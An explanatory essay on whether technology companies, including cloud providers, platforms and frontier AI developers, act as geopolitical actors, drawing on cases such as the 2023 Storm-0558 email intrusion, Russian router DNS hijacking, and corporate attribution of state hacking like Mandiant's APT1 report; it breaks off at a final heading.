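# Technology companies as geopolitical actors in diplomacy and war

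## The companies and what they control

Technology companies run much of the equipment and software that governments use to communicate, keep records and fight wars, so their decisions have effects abroad. Since about 2010, some of them have publicly accused governments of hacking, disabled hackers' servers, supplied countries at war, stopped serving whole countries and received ambassadors whose job is to deal with them. Scholars dispute whether any of this makes a company a rival to a state. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the companies run, what they can see as a result and whose laws they obey.

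### What each kind of company controls

A cloud provider rents out computers. A ministry or bank that might once have run its own servers stores its files and runs its programs in the provider's data centres, and reaches them over the internet. The largest providers, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They group their data centres into cloud regions, each in a particular country or part of one, and a customer usually picks the region where its data will be stored. Amazon's cloud has customers in 190 countries, according to *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*, an essay by Duffy, a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta account for more than 70 percent of the capacity of international undersea cables, up from less than 10 percent just over a decade ago.

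A fault at one of these companies can affect services far away. In October 2025 a glitch at an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia disrupted banking services in Britain and grounded flights of two American airlines. A provider can also suspend an account on purpose, and a government that keeps its email, tax records and identity checks with one provider would lose access to all of them at once.

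Microsoft controls Windows, Apple controls macOS and iOS, and Google controls Android. These operating systems start a computer or phone and let every other program run. The companies' power over a foreign government's machines comes mostly from updates. When someone finds a security hole, the company writes the fix, and it decides how many years to keep fixing old versions. Apple and Google also run the app stores that most people outside China use to get phone apps, and can withdraw an app from a single country.

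Much public debate takes place on online platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X. Their operators set the rules for posts, close accounts and write the ranking software that determines how far a post spreads. A government may therefore face a foreign owner who can reach its voters directly. In *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial*, Bradford (2026) gives the example of Elon Musk, the owner of X, who used the platform to raise the visibility of the far-right party Alternative for Germany ahead of German elections.

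Frontier AI companies, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general AI models. A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. These companies keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they own or rent, and sell access over the internet. Every request is processed on those servers, so the company can log it, refuse it or close the user's account, whether the user is a student or a foreign ministry. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights, and anyone who has downloaded the file can run the model without asking the developer.

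Governments also depend on these companies to know what new AI models can and cannot do. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that this knowledge sits mainly inside the companies that build the models, so a sudden jump in ability could catch a government unprepared. He also raises the possibility that the companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or content rules.

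### Domains, command servers and threat intelligence

Security companies protect customers against hackers and collect evidence about the hackers in the process. Some install software on customers' computers that reports suspicious activity back to the company. Microsoft does this on a very large scale alongside its other businesses. Others watch internet traffic, as Lumen does through its research unit, Black Lotus Labs. Lumen is an American company that runs part of the internet's backbone, the long-distance lines that join networks together. The knowledge of attackers that companies gain in these ways is called threat intelligence.

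Much of that knowledge concerns domains and servers. A domain is a name, such as example.org, that stands for the numerical address of a server. To find the address, a computer sends the name to a Domain Name System (DNS) server, which looks it up. Anyone who controls the DNS server can send users to the wrong address.

A group within Russian military intelligence, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, hijacked DNS requests on a large scale from at least August 2025. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) describes how the group broke into poorly secured routers in homes and small offices and changed their settings, so that the computers behind them sent their DNS requests to servers the group ran. Usually those servers returned the right address, so connections worked normally and the attackers learned only which sites people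 were looking up. For a few chosen targets, the servers returned a false address, which led to a machine posing as the target's mail service. The victim would get a warning about an invalid certificate, the digital document by which a site proves its identity. If the victim clicked past it, the attackers could read the traffic in plain text. Microsoft saw this happen to users of its own webmail, and also to servers it did not host, at three or more government organisations in Africa.

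Microsoft identified more than 200 organisations and 5,000 consumer devices affected by the campaign. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Lumen found more than 18,000 routers at the peak in December 2025, with foreign ministries among the main targets. The figures are compatible because the two companies counted different things and each had a different, incomplete view of the campaign. Lumen also dated the start of the mass break-ins to 6 August 2025, one day after Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a report on malicious software.

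A command server is a computer that attackers use to send instructions to the machines they have broken into, and often to receive stolen files from them. The companies whose lines carry this traffic can notice it. One of them, Lumen, observed a large volume of data moving between a command server and a handful of organisations from December 2022 to March 2023, during an espionage campaign. The organisations included an Indian foreign ministry office in Europe and an Indian defence organisation. Such traffic records show the two ends of a connection and the amount of data, but usually not what was in the files.

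Lumen claims in its marketing that it sees campaigns much earlier than the victims do. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound up to a point, because attackers have to set up and test their servers before using them, and the tests cross somebody's network.

### One attack on a ministry's email

In May 2023 hackers began reading US State Department email hosted on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service. They belonged to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and that investigators link to the Chinese government. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of officials and private experts that examined major cyber incidents.

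The hackers known as Storm-0558 could open Microsoft cloud mailboxes without passwords. When a user signs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the mail server checks the signature before opening the mailbox. Storm-0558 had somehow obtained a signing key that Microsoft made in 2016, so it could create its own tokens. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put it off. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checks signatures made government and business mail servers accept it too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to almost any mailbox on the service, anywhere in the world.

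The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. On 15 June its security staff saw anomalies in access to the mail system. The next day they got several alerts from a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which searched a log of every access to a mailbox. Only customers who paid for a premium licence could see that log, and the department was one of them. Earlier alerts had been harmless, but the staff investigated these and contacted Microsoft the same day. By 19 June they knew that an intruder had been in six accounts, including those of people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

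At that point the department knew that someone was reading its mail, but it could not tell how or who else was affected, because Microsoft held the forged tokens and the records of their use elsewhere. On 26 June Microsoft found that the tokens were signed with its own 2016 key. It later found that the intrusion had affected 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts around the world. One of the organisations was the US Commerce Department, where the hackers had entered the Commerce Secretary's mailbox. The department learned of this from Microsoft on 23 June, four days after an organisation in Britain received a similar notice. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, only Microsoft could have identified most of the victims.

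Microsoft could also end the attack remotely. Between 24 and 27 June, it disabled the key and cleared credentials derived from it. Almost immediately, it saw the hackers turn to phishing (sending deceptive messages) to try to get back in. By then they had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

But Microsoft's knowledge of the intrusion had large gaps. It did not detect the theft of its key, and it learned of the intrusion from a customer. Its logs normally went back 30 days, so the break-in may have begun earlier than the date it published. Its staff investigated 46 hypotheses about how the key got out, but had not found the answer when the Board finished its review in March 2024. The government had sources that Microsoft lacked. The FBI shared details of the group and its methods, and the State Department found one more compromised account by analysing a seized server.

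Microsoft also left an inaccurate public account of the espionage operation against the US government uncorrected for six months. In September 2023 it said the probable cause was a file saved during a system crash. It realised soon afterwards that the statement was inaccurate and told the Board so in November, but corrected it only in March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly. The Board judged the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

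### Home state and host state

A company's home state is the state whose law governs its headquarters. A host state is a foreign state in which the company operates or sells. Microsoft's home state is the United States, and it has host states all over the world. Advanced Television's *Research* mentions Microsoft's plans to expand a cloud region in Malaysia and to open another in India in 2026. Malaysian police can physically reach machines in Malaysia, and Malaysian courts can give orders to the people who work there, but Microsoft is still subject to American law.

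US and EU law can place conflicting duties on companies that hold customer data. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must comply with a valid US order for data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's order does not by itself justify sending personal data out of the EU. A company that receives a US warrant for a European customer's email may have to satisfy both laws.

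A company's home state can also forbid a service altogether. Duffy recounts that in June 2024 the US Treasury compelled the big American cloud companies to drop their clients in Russia. Fear of such orders is one reason governments pursue digital sovereignty, the ability to run essential digital services without a foreign company's or government's permission.

Host states have power over companies because they control entry to their markets. According to Bradford, a company must follow local law or leave. Leaving is expensive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once hinted that his company might not offer its products in the European Union because of its rules, but he withdrew the threat within days. States with smaller markets have less bargaining power. Supervision is also uneven. The board that questioned Microsoft about the 2023 break-in was American, although the victims included organisations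 in Britain and people linked to Latin America and the Middle East.

### Market shares and spending

Three American companies hold most of the world's cloud market. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives these estimates by the analysts Synergy Research Group:

| Company | Home state | Share, third quarter 2025 | Share, third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | 29% | 26% |
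| Microsoft | United States | 20% | 19% |
| Google | United States | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | United States | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | China | 4% | 4% |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 61 percent of the $168 billion that businesses and other organisations spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their combined share at 63 percent a year earlier and 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023. Their share is therefore about the same as it was three years ago, though the market is about two and a half times as large. AI companies have begun to appear in the ranking. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had 3 percent in the latest quarter, and Anthropic had 2 percent. These shares depend on what the analyst counts. For the third quarter of 2025, Advanced Television reported 11 percent for Google, two points below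 Synergy's figure.

Private investment in AI far exceeds public spending, at least in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the US government spent about $5.9 billion on AI contracts, grants and similar agreements in 2024, and about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Private investment in American AI was more than $109 billion in 2024, a figure that Segal cites, and $285.9 billion in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count. The comparison is rough because the private figure covers investment in companies, while the public one comes from open procurement records, which leave out classified work. Stanford could find only contract data for European governments. Those contracts were worth about $3.7 billion from 2013 to 2024, but many of the amounts are ceilings that the buyers may never reach.

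Private and public spending on AI have both grown since. According to Bradford, forecasters in early 2026 expected Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to spend about $700 billion on AI that year. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* puts US federal AI contracts in 2026 at $7.2 billion in committed funds. The contracts would be worth $91.8 billion if agencies used them fully, and the Defense Department accounts for about $90 billion of that. In July 2026 the government also pledged $5 billion for AI in the scientific research it backs (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

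China funds AI with a different mix of public and private money. American private investment in AI was 23 times Chinese private investment in 2025, but Stanford HAI warns that this comparison probably understates China's total investment. Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in companies, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

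## What makes a company a geopolitical actor

Investment and market share measure a company's size, which is a poor guide to its place in world politics. Bradford notes that the stock market valued Nvidia, the American designer of AI chips, at $4.5 trillion in January 2026, and that only three countries have a gross domestic product above $5 trillion. This compares the value of a whole company with what a country produces in a single year, so revenue is a fairer measure. *Digital Switzerlands* (Eichensehr 2019) cites a ranking of governments and corporations by revenue in 2015. Apple came 25th, several places above Switzerland. The supermarket chain Walmart came 15th, although foreign ministries do not depend on it for their email.

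### Four conditions

A geopolitical actor is a body that affects relations between states through its own aims, means, recognition and discretion. This is a working test drawn from several authors, none of whom states it in this form.

- Aims: the company wants particular states to do something, or to stop doing it.
- Means: the company controls something that states need or fear.
- Recognition: governments deal with the company directly as a counterpart, on matters such as security, and not only as a taxpayer or supplier.
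- Discretion: the company can choose a course that its home state did not order and may oppose.

A company's aim may be commercial. Eichensehr finds that technology companies act from a mix of profit, personal conviction and Silicon Valley culture, and she notes that scholars also struggle to separate interests from ideals when they explain what states do. In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work on AI for a US military targeting programme, and some resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. Its managers may have agreed with the protesters or feared losing scarce engineers, but in either case the company had taken a position towards a state.

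To be a geopolitical actor, a company must have means that matter to governments. *Digital Disintegration* (2025), an article in the journal *International Organization*, uses the term "infrastructural power" for the private authority that comes from controlling the technical foundations of AI, such as advanced chips and the models on which other products rest. A company can have this power without using it, since a government that depends on a cloud provider may act cautiously toward it even if the provider has never threatened to withdraw its services.

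No country has recognized a technology company as a state, and recognition as a geopolitical actor does not require it. Denmark came closest in 2017, when it sent an ambassador to Silicon Valley and its foreign minister called technology companies "a type of new nations". He was describing their influence, and the appointment gave them no legal status.

Discretion is the hardest condition to observe, because a company that agrees with its home state behaves just like one that obeys it. A company that acted before any official spoke was not following an order, and open disagreement with the state is also evidence of discretion. The best evidence comes from companies that are subject to the same law but make different choices. Microsoft said it would sell AI to the Pentagon a few months after Google gave up its targeting work, so American law evidently allowed both choices.

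### Contractors, lobbyists, instruments and arenas

A contractor supplies what a state has ordered. Eichensehr contrasts consumer technology companies with Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, American arms makers whose customers are governments. A contractor may have formidable capabilities, but the government sets the aims. The company stops acting as a contractor when it withholds its product or dictates how the government may use it.

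A company that lobbies has its own aims but relies on a state to achieve them. According to Bradford, American technology companies tell legislators that laws weakening them would harm the country in its race with China, but Congress still decides whether to pass those laws. Nearly every large company lobbies, so a test that counted lobbying would classify nearly all of them as geopolitical actors.

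A company is an instrument of its home state when it carries out the state's policy because the state owns it, controls it or has given it a binding order. For this reason, Eichensehr largely confines her argument to American and western European companies. The Chinese government has pushed for ownership stakes in some of the country's biggest technology companies, including Tencent, and for direct control over them. Such a company would find it hard to persuade anyone that it is independent.

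An arena is a place where states compete, sometimes without its owner noticing. Russian agents used Facebook and Twitter to influence the 2016 American election. Facebook later admitted that it had been watching for phishing and malicious software and had been too slow to spot this kind of operation. Its service affected relations between the United States and Russia without any decision by the company. Once Facebook began to look for and close accounts used in such operations, it was making decisions about a foreign government's conduct, though under heavy pressure from Congress.

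One company can fill several of these roles in the same year with different governments, so the test works better on a single episode than on a company as a whole.

### Bremmer's technopolar argument

The best-known case for calling these companies geopolitical actors appeared in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in October 2021. Its author was Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group. Bremmer (2021), in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, coined the word "technopolar" on the pattern of "unipolar" and "bipolar", which describe a world with one or two dominant states. His own summary, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, contains these premises:

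1. States have been the main powers in world affairs since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. They controlled war, law, public goods and the flow of information.
2. A few companies now own a growing share of the infrastructure on which governments and economies run, including cloud computing, payment systems and telecommunications.
3. These companies also write and enforce the rules of digital space, where states have limited power. Bremmer calls this a form of sovereignty.
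4. More and more of social, economic and military life is moving into digital space, so the companies' power will grow.
5. Earlier corporate giants, such as the East India Company and Exxon, operated in physical space and through governments, which stayed at least nominally in charge. Technology companies act in a space that they created.

Bremmer concludes that the companies compete with states for influence and are geopolitical actors in their own right. In a passage quoted in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, he adds that they maintain foreign relations and answer to shareholders, employees, users and other constituencies. Their intentions therefore matter, and he sorts the companies into three groups by intention. Globalist companies want states to leave them alone so that they can sell everywhere. Nationalist companies also sell abroad but serve their home state's interests.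 Techno-utopian companies have charismatic founders who hope to outlast the nation state and take over its responsibilities.

His main evidence is the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used. No government had told them to. The episode is good evidence that the companies had discretion and means, but they were American companies acting against an American politician, so it shows little about relations between states.

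The historical contrast is weaker still, because the East India Company had an army and a territory and was closer to being a state than any cloud provider is. Eichensehr notes that it ruled India as a government itself, rather than only operating through governments, and historians describe it collecting taxes, conducting diplomacy and waging war.

Some of the companies on Bremmer's list do not fit either. His 2021 article extended the claim to the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) still counted Alibaba and Tencent among the "independent, sovereign actors" of the digital world. But Bremmer later wrote that Beijing had been bringing its technology companies under total control since 2020, so although these companies had size and means, they had little discretion in dealing with their home state.

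"Sovereignty" is probably the wrong word even for the American companies. Eichensehr compares them with the four meanings of sovereignty distinguished by the political scientist Stephen Krasner: recognition by other states, exclusion of outside authority from a territory, effective control within one's borders, and control over what crosses them. She finds that the companies have none of these, though they come closest to the last because they regulate so much of what their users send and receive. Very few states have all four, but other states still regard those that lack one as states, and they do not regard companies that way.

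The word "technopolar" has nonetheless spread. A *Washington Post* columnist introduced it as a term that "experts" use, and a commentary on a Tufts University web page pointed out that the column's link led to Bremmer's own essay.

### What states keep

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, answered Bremmer in *Foreign Policy* in November 2021. He begins with people's loyalty to their states, according to the extract in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). He argues that the number of independent states has grown steadily since 1945 because national groups still want the security and self-government that only their own state can provide. He adds that people turn to their government in an emergency, not to a company such as Apple, and that citizens of nearly every country will go to war for their country.

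Walt also points to governments' legal power over companies, which enjoy limited liability and legal personhood because governments granted them. A statute protects American platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post, and Congress could take that protection away. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not buy the chips it needed because a government blocked the sales. States also keep the legitimate use of force. On territory, Clifford's *The State vs Big Tech vs Blockchains* quotes Walt: "Physical space is essential; digital space is optional."

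Bremmer had already conceded part of this, writing that corporations are creations of the state and that their servers, money and staff are on territory where some government enforces its laws. The two men differ mainly over how far states will use that power and what the companies can do in the meantime.

Walt's reply is a strong argument against the idea that companies will replace states, but a much weaker one against the claim that they act alongside them. A company can be weaker and shorter-lived than France and still affect what France can do this year. The remark about digital space is also less convincing now. A ministry that keeps its mail and records in a foreign company's cloud cannot treat them as optional, at least not for the years that moving them might take. The Huawei case supports Walt on state power and also illustrates the role of instrument, because the chip suppliers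 stopped selling on a government's orders.

Bradford, writing in 2026, accepts much of both positions. She calls the companies leading geopolitical actors for a reason beyond their wealth. Governments once paid for military technology that later found civilian uses, but armies now adapt products that Silicon Valley first built for commercial customers. She also insists that states can coerce the companies by shutting them out of domestic markets, blocking their mergers and making them pay digital taxes.

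Bradford sees the main uncertainty as whether governments want to use these powers. The US technology industry has so far avoided binding regulation by presenting itself as indispensable against China. The European Union, long the most eager regulator, has begun to simplify its AI rules because it worries about falling behind. If she is right, much of the companies' discretion exists because states tolerate it, and states could take it away. But a company's actions may already have had considerable effects by the time a legislature stops it.

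### Bargaining and neutrality

Scholars were describing diplomacy between states and companies well before the commercial internet. *Rival States, Rival Firms* (Strange, Stopford and Henley, 1991) studied multinational companies in Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia and proposed that diplomacy had become triangular, with states negotiating with companies as well as with other states, and companies negotiating with one another.

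*The New Diplomacy*, the book's opening chapter by Stopford and Strange, argues that states had once sought power to gain wealth but now sought wealth to gain power, above all the power to keep order at home. They therefore competed less for territory than for the means of creating wealth on the territory they had. Companies controlled many of those means, and governments came to recognise that they depended on these companies. Middlebury's *Strange*, a summary of her later work, adds that companies had leverage because cheaper transport and communication let them choose where to produce. In *States, Firms and Diplomacy*, Strange (1992) urged scholars to study companies as actors in world politics. Stopford (2005) recalled in *Revisiting Rival States* that governments had gone from suspecting multinationals to offering them many incentives.

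This older account explains means and recognition better than Bremmer's does, and without referring to sovereignty. It also shows that companies have long negotiated with governments, which is why the recognition condition has to exclude ordinary talks over taxes and factories. The manufacturers that Stopford and Strange studied had the most leverage before they invested, since a host state can tax or seize a factory once it is built. A cloud or software company, however, may gain leverage after the sale, as the customer grows more dependent and the company keeps control of the updates and accounts.

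Eichensehr examines a bolder claim from the industry itself. In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that technology companies should become a "trusted and neutral Digital Switzerland", protecting customers everywhere and helping no government attack them anywhere. She separates two ideas in the phrase: companies' parity with the states that regulate them, and their neutrality between states.

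Neutrality in this sense means that a company will do for the United States only what it would do for every government. This policy makes commercial sense for companies that earn most of their revenue abroad. In 2017 Alphabet earned 47 percent of its revenue in the United States, and Apple about 37 percent. In 2016 Apple refused to write software that would help the FBI open the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California, arguing that other governments would soon demand the same tool. Just before the court hearing, the FBI dropped its demand because it had paid a private party for another way into the phone, so no court decided whether Apple had the right to refuse.

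Microsoft resisted an American warrant for emails stored in Ireland and won in a federal appeals court. While the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which ended the dispute. A company can challenge its home state's officials in court, and may win, but the legislature can then rewrite the law it relied on.

Eichensehr models governments, companies and users as a triangle to predict when companies will resist a government. Companies tend to fight when they have a plausible legal argument and can credibly claim to protect users from a government. They tend to comply when they think users and government want the same thing, as when a democracy enforces its own law on hate speech. The model fits the Apple case well. It gives less guidance in an autocracy, where local law may not reflect anything users want. In 2017 Apple removed apps for getting round censorship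 from its Chinese app store, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, argued that staying in the market served people there better than leaving. Eichensehr considers that defence highly debatable. Companies also decide for themselves what their users' interests are, and they can be wrong.

She finds the Swiss comparison only partly apt. Unlike the companies, Switzerland never has to choose between obeying a foreign government and leaving. Neutrality can also become complicity. During the Second World War, Swiss banks continued to do business with Germany, which helped it obtain foreign currency for its war economy. But a geopolitical actor does not have to be neutral and may take a side, provided it makes that choice itself.

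### When company and state power fuse

*The Technopolar Paradox* (Bremmer, 2025) begins with Elon Musk's Starlink satellites, which kept Ukraine online after Russia's invasion. Musk then declined to switch them on for a Ukrainian strike near Crimea. Bremmer still held that companies rival states, but he no longer expected either to win outright.

States had fought back. The European Union passed two large laws on platforms, Washington restricted exports of advanced chips, and China subdued its technology sector. Trade barriers hurt globalist companies such as Apple and Tesla, which had relied on open markets and international supply chains, and helped companies with close ties to the American government. Among the latter, Bremmer names Microsoft, which in 2017 had wanted to be a neutral "Digital Switzerland", and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software. New technologies such as AI and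 quantum computing also needed more state support than earlier platforms had.

Some of the founders whom Bremmer had called techno-utopians responded by trying to take over the state they had hoped to escape. Musk spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 elections, then led a government office that dismissed civil servants and gathered federal data while he still ran his companies. Bremmer describes a United States where technology companies increasingly shape policy, facing a China where the state commands them. Other governments hesitate to regulate American companies because Washington might retaliate. In the shorter *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he concludes that the concern is whether open societies can survive the fusion of government and technology companies' power.

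When a company and a state fuse, it is harder to tell whether the company is an actor or an instrument. If a company's owner helps write a policy that the company then obeys, the order came from the state but the aim came from the company. Disputes between the two are then the best guide to which role the company is playing. Bremmer noted that President Trump's tariffs damaged the globalist companies, and that his policies on immigration and science often ran against what his technology allies wanted. Capture of the state was therefore far from complete, even in the months when Musk's influence was greatest. Bremmer acknowledged that the partnership might not last, and Musk was already signalling that he would step back.

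### Three invented cases

Suppose that a finance ministry orders a cloud company in its own country to close a foreign central bank's accounts within ten days, as part of a sanctions package. The company complies on the tenth day. It has means, because the bank loses its records, but it lacks discretion, because the law punishes refusal. The home state made the decision and the company carried it out. The company might count as a geopolitical actor if it also shut out hospitals and universities that the order did not mention. Even then, its lawyers' fear of a fine might explain the extra closures better than any aim towards the foreign state.

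A security company might learn overnight of an invasion and by morning be defending the invaded country's ministries free of charge. No government has asked it to, so it is acting at its own discretion. The ministries need the help, and their ministers are soon calling the company's chief executive. Whether the company is a geopolitical actor depends on its aims, which are still unclear. If it protects every customer under attack, including those on the invader's side, it is running its normal service in wartime. If it helps one country because it wants that country to hold out, it is a geopolitical actor. If its home state later began to pay for the work and specify what it wants, the company would be turning into a contractor.

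A final example is a company whose AI analyses aerial images and which refuses to let its own country's army use the product to choose targets. The law allows it to refuse, so it has discretion, and it wants something from its own state. Whether it is a geopolitical actor therefore depends on its means. If the army can buy an equivalent from a competitor within a month, the company loses a contract and nothing changes abroad. Google's withdrawal in 2018 was probably of this kind, since Microsoft was willing to sell the Pentagon AI and Amazon's chief executive argued that technology companies should work with the Pentagon. If no competitor has anything comparable, the refusal limits what the army can do to an adversary, and the company has affected relations between two states. The government could then pass a law compelling the sale, in which case the company would still own a product that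 states need but would no longer have discretion over selling it.

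## Naming a state as the attacker

Security companies often publish reports that blame a foreign government for a hacking campaign. No law requires them to, and a company that does so may lose customers or endanger its staff in the country it accuses. These reports are therefore good evidence of how much discretion companies have and how they use it.

Attribution means judging that a particular group or state carried out a cyberattack, but people use the word for three separate acts. An analyst may conclude that several break-ins are the work of one group without knowing who its members are. Further evidence may link that group to a government. A company may then publicly accuse the government, which is as much a political decision as a technical one, but companies often stop before this step.

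### From break-ins to a group

An appendix to *APT1* (2013), a report by the American security company Mandiant, explains how the company groups break-ins. Its analysts look for details that recur across victims, such as the address that sent a phishing email, an unusual encryption routine, or the name of a command server written into a malicious program. Rarer details count for more. The use of HTRAN, a relay program that anyone could download, is almost no evidence of who used it. A custom-made backdoor (a program that gives hidden access to a machine) is much stronger evidence if nobody has seen it elsewhere. Even that is generally not enough for Mandiant, because groups share code and staff and sometimes attack the same target together. The company's standard is proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", but unlike a prosecutor, it decides for itself whether it has met that standard.

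Each company works from data from its own customers and sensors, so two companies may draw the boundaries of a group differently and give it different names. The Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398* lists at least six other names for the group in Mandiant's report, including Comment Crew and Byzantine Candor.

### From a group to a government

In February 2026, Unit 42, the threat intelligence arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, published a report on a group it calls TGR-STA-1030. The prefix is a temporary label for activity that appears to serve a state. Over the previous year the group had broken into at least 70 organisations, mostly government bodies, in 37 countries. The report on these "Shadow Campaigns" relies on several kinds of evidence, some much easier to fake than others.

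The attackers' working hours matched the GMT+8 time zone, which includes China but also Singapore, Taiwan, the Philippines and Western Australia, and a careful group could work another country's hours. Their targets suggested a motive. On 31 October 2025, they connected to at least 200 Honduran government IP addresses, a month before an election in which both candidates were open to restoring relations with Taiwan. But the group scanned government systems linked to 155 countries in two months, and with that many targets, some attacks would coincide with political events by chance.

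Operators' mistakes are better evidence. The group normally hid behind rented servers and anonymity services, but several times a relay failed or someone forgot to set it up, and the attackers connected directly from the network of an internet provider in their own region. One operator also used the nickname "JackMa", after the founder of Alibaba or someone of the same name. The nickname is weaker evidence than the direct connections because anybody could plant it, while faking a trail of failed relays would take months of consistent effort.

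Unit 42 had "high confidence" that the group was aligned with a state and operated out of Asia. Companies borrow such phrases from intelligence agencies, which use them to describe the quality of the evidence rather than a numerical probability. The phrase applies only to the claim it is attached to, so readers cannot infer from it how confident the analysts were about any one country in Asia.

### Google and China, 2010

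In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack on its corporate network and the theft of some of its intellectual property. Its engineers reportedly got into one of the attackers' servers while investigating. On 12 January 2010 its chief legal officer, David Drummond, disclosed the attack in *A new approach to China* (2010). He wrote that it had originated from China, that it had also hit at least twenty other large companies, and that a main goal was to read the Gmail of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers had reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details but no messages. Separately, outsiders had regularly entered the accounts of dozens of people who campaigned for human rights in China, probably by phishing or infecting their computers.

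Drummond did not say that the Chinese government was behind the attack. Villeneuve (2010), in *Google's New Approach*, a note for the Canadian research centre Citizen Lab, observed the next day that the government's role was unclear. But Google aimed its response at the government. It announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search engine, even if that meant closing the service. Google had agreed to the censorship when it launched the search engine in 2006.

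The US government followed Google's lead. Nextgov's *Clinton queries China about Google's cyberattack allegations* (2010) reports that Google was working with American authorities on the investigation and had briefed Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, who asked Beijing for an explanation on the day of Google's announcement. A week later, her adviser Alec Ross said that the State Department was "not the foreign policy arm of Google" and that the dispute was mainly between the companies and China. AFP's *Clinton calls for Chinese probe into Google cyberattacks* (2010) also quotes China's vice foreign minister, who did not want the case linked to US-China relations. Both governments had reasons to play the matter down, but their statements are consistent with Google having acted first.

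Google kept censoring results while it negotiated, but Chinese officials refused to change their position. Their spokesman had already said that foreign companies, including Google, must obey Chinese law, according to CECC's *chinese official calls chinese internet open in response to google* (2010). In March, Google stopped censoring and redirected its mainland users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong (Google, 2010). It stressed that executives in the United States had made the decision and that no employee in China should be held responsible.

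Google had shown that it could defy a host state without an order from its home state, but it did not change Chinese policy. Its share of the Chinese search market fell from 36.2 percent in August 2009 to 1.7 percent in November 2013. It later developed a prototype of Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and announced in 2019 that it had ended the project.

### Mandiant and Unit 61398

In January 2010 Mandiant was as cautious as Google. It wrote that the Chinese government might authorise such intrusions but that nobody could determine how far it was involved. On 19 February 2013 it named a military unit, concluding that the group it called APT1 (for "advanced persistent threat") was Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. The group had stolen hundreds of terabytes of data from 141 organisations since 2006.

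The evidence that the attackers worked from Shanghai was strong. Mandiant observed 1,905 remote logins to the attackers' servers, and in 1,849 of them the keyboard was set to Simplified Chinese. Although HTRAN did not help identify the group, it was very useful for locating it. To relay a victim's traffic, an operator had to enter the address that should receive it, and 613 of the 614 addresses entered belonged to four blocks of Shanghai addresses.

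China's censorship also helped the investigators. China blocks Facebook and Twitter, and the operators could reach them most easily through the servers they used for attacks abroad. Those who did so exposed their personal accounts. One man, who called himself UglyGorilla, had registered a domain for the group in 2004 with an email address that later appeared in a leaked list of a hacking site's users. The list showed that he had joined the site from one of the Shanghai address blocks. On another site he gave his name as Wang Dong.

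The link to Unit 61398 was more circumstantial. The unit had a twelve-storey building in Shanghai's Pudong district and special fibre-optic lines that China Telecom had supplied for national defence, and it required its staff to know English. APT1 worked from the same part of the city, needed the same skills and was of a similar size. Mandiant considered only one alternative, that a secret organisation was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. But Pudong had about five million inhabitants, and the attackers could also have been contractors or employees of another state body. Mandiant's conclusion has still held up well. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of the unit, including Wang Dong, although none of them has stood trial.

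Mandiant had a commercial reason to publish, since it sold services to victims of such attacks. Virus Bulletin (2013), a trade publication, noted that the report came out a week before the RSA conference, a major event for the security industry, but judged it far too detailed to dismiss as publicity. The company also gave away more than 3,000 indicators, such as domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, which others could use to search their own networks. It expected reprisals from China, and Mcwhorter (2013), in *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, acknowledged that the attackers would also change their methods and become harder to follow.

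The report shows why a company's attribution can be more useful than a government's. Mandiant used no classified information, so it could publish its evidence for rivals to check. Governments often have better sources, such as intercepted communications, but would lose them by revealing them. Companies can also be faster. Google published less than a month after it detected the attack, while the American charges came fifteen months after Mandiant's report, though a criminal charge requires a higher standard of proof.

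### Palo Alto Networks holds back

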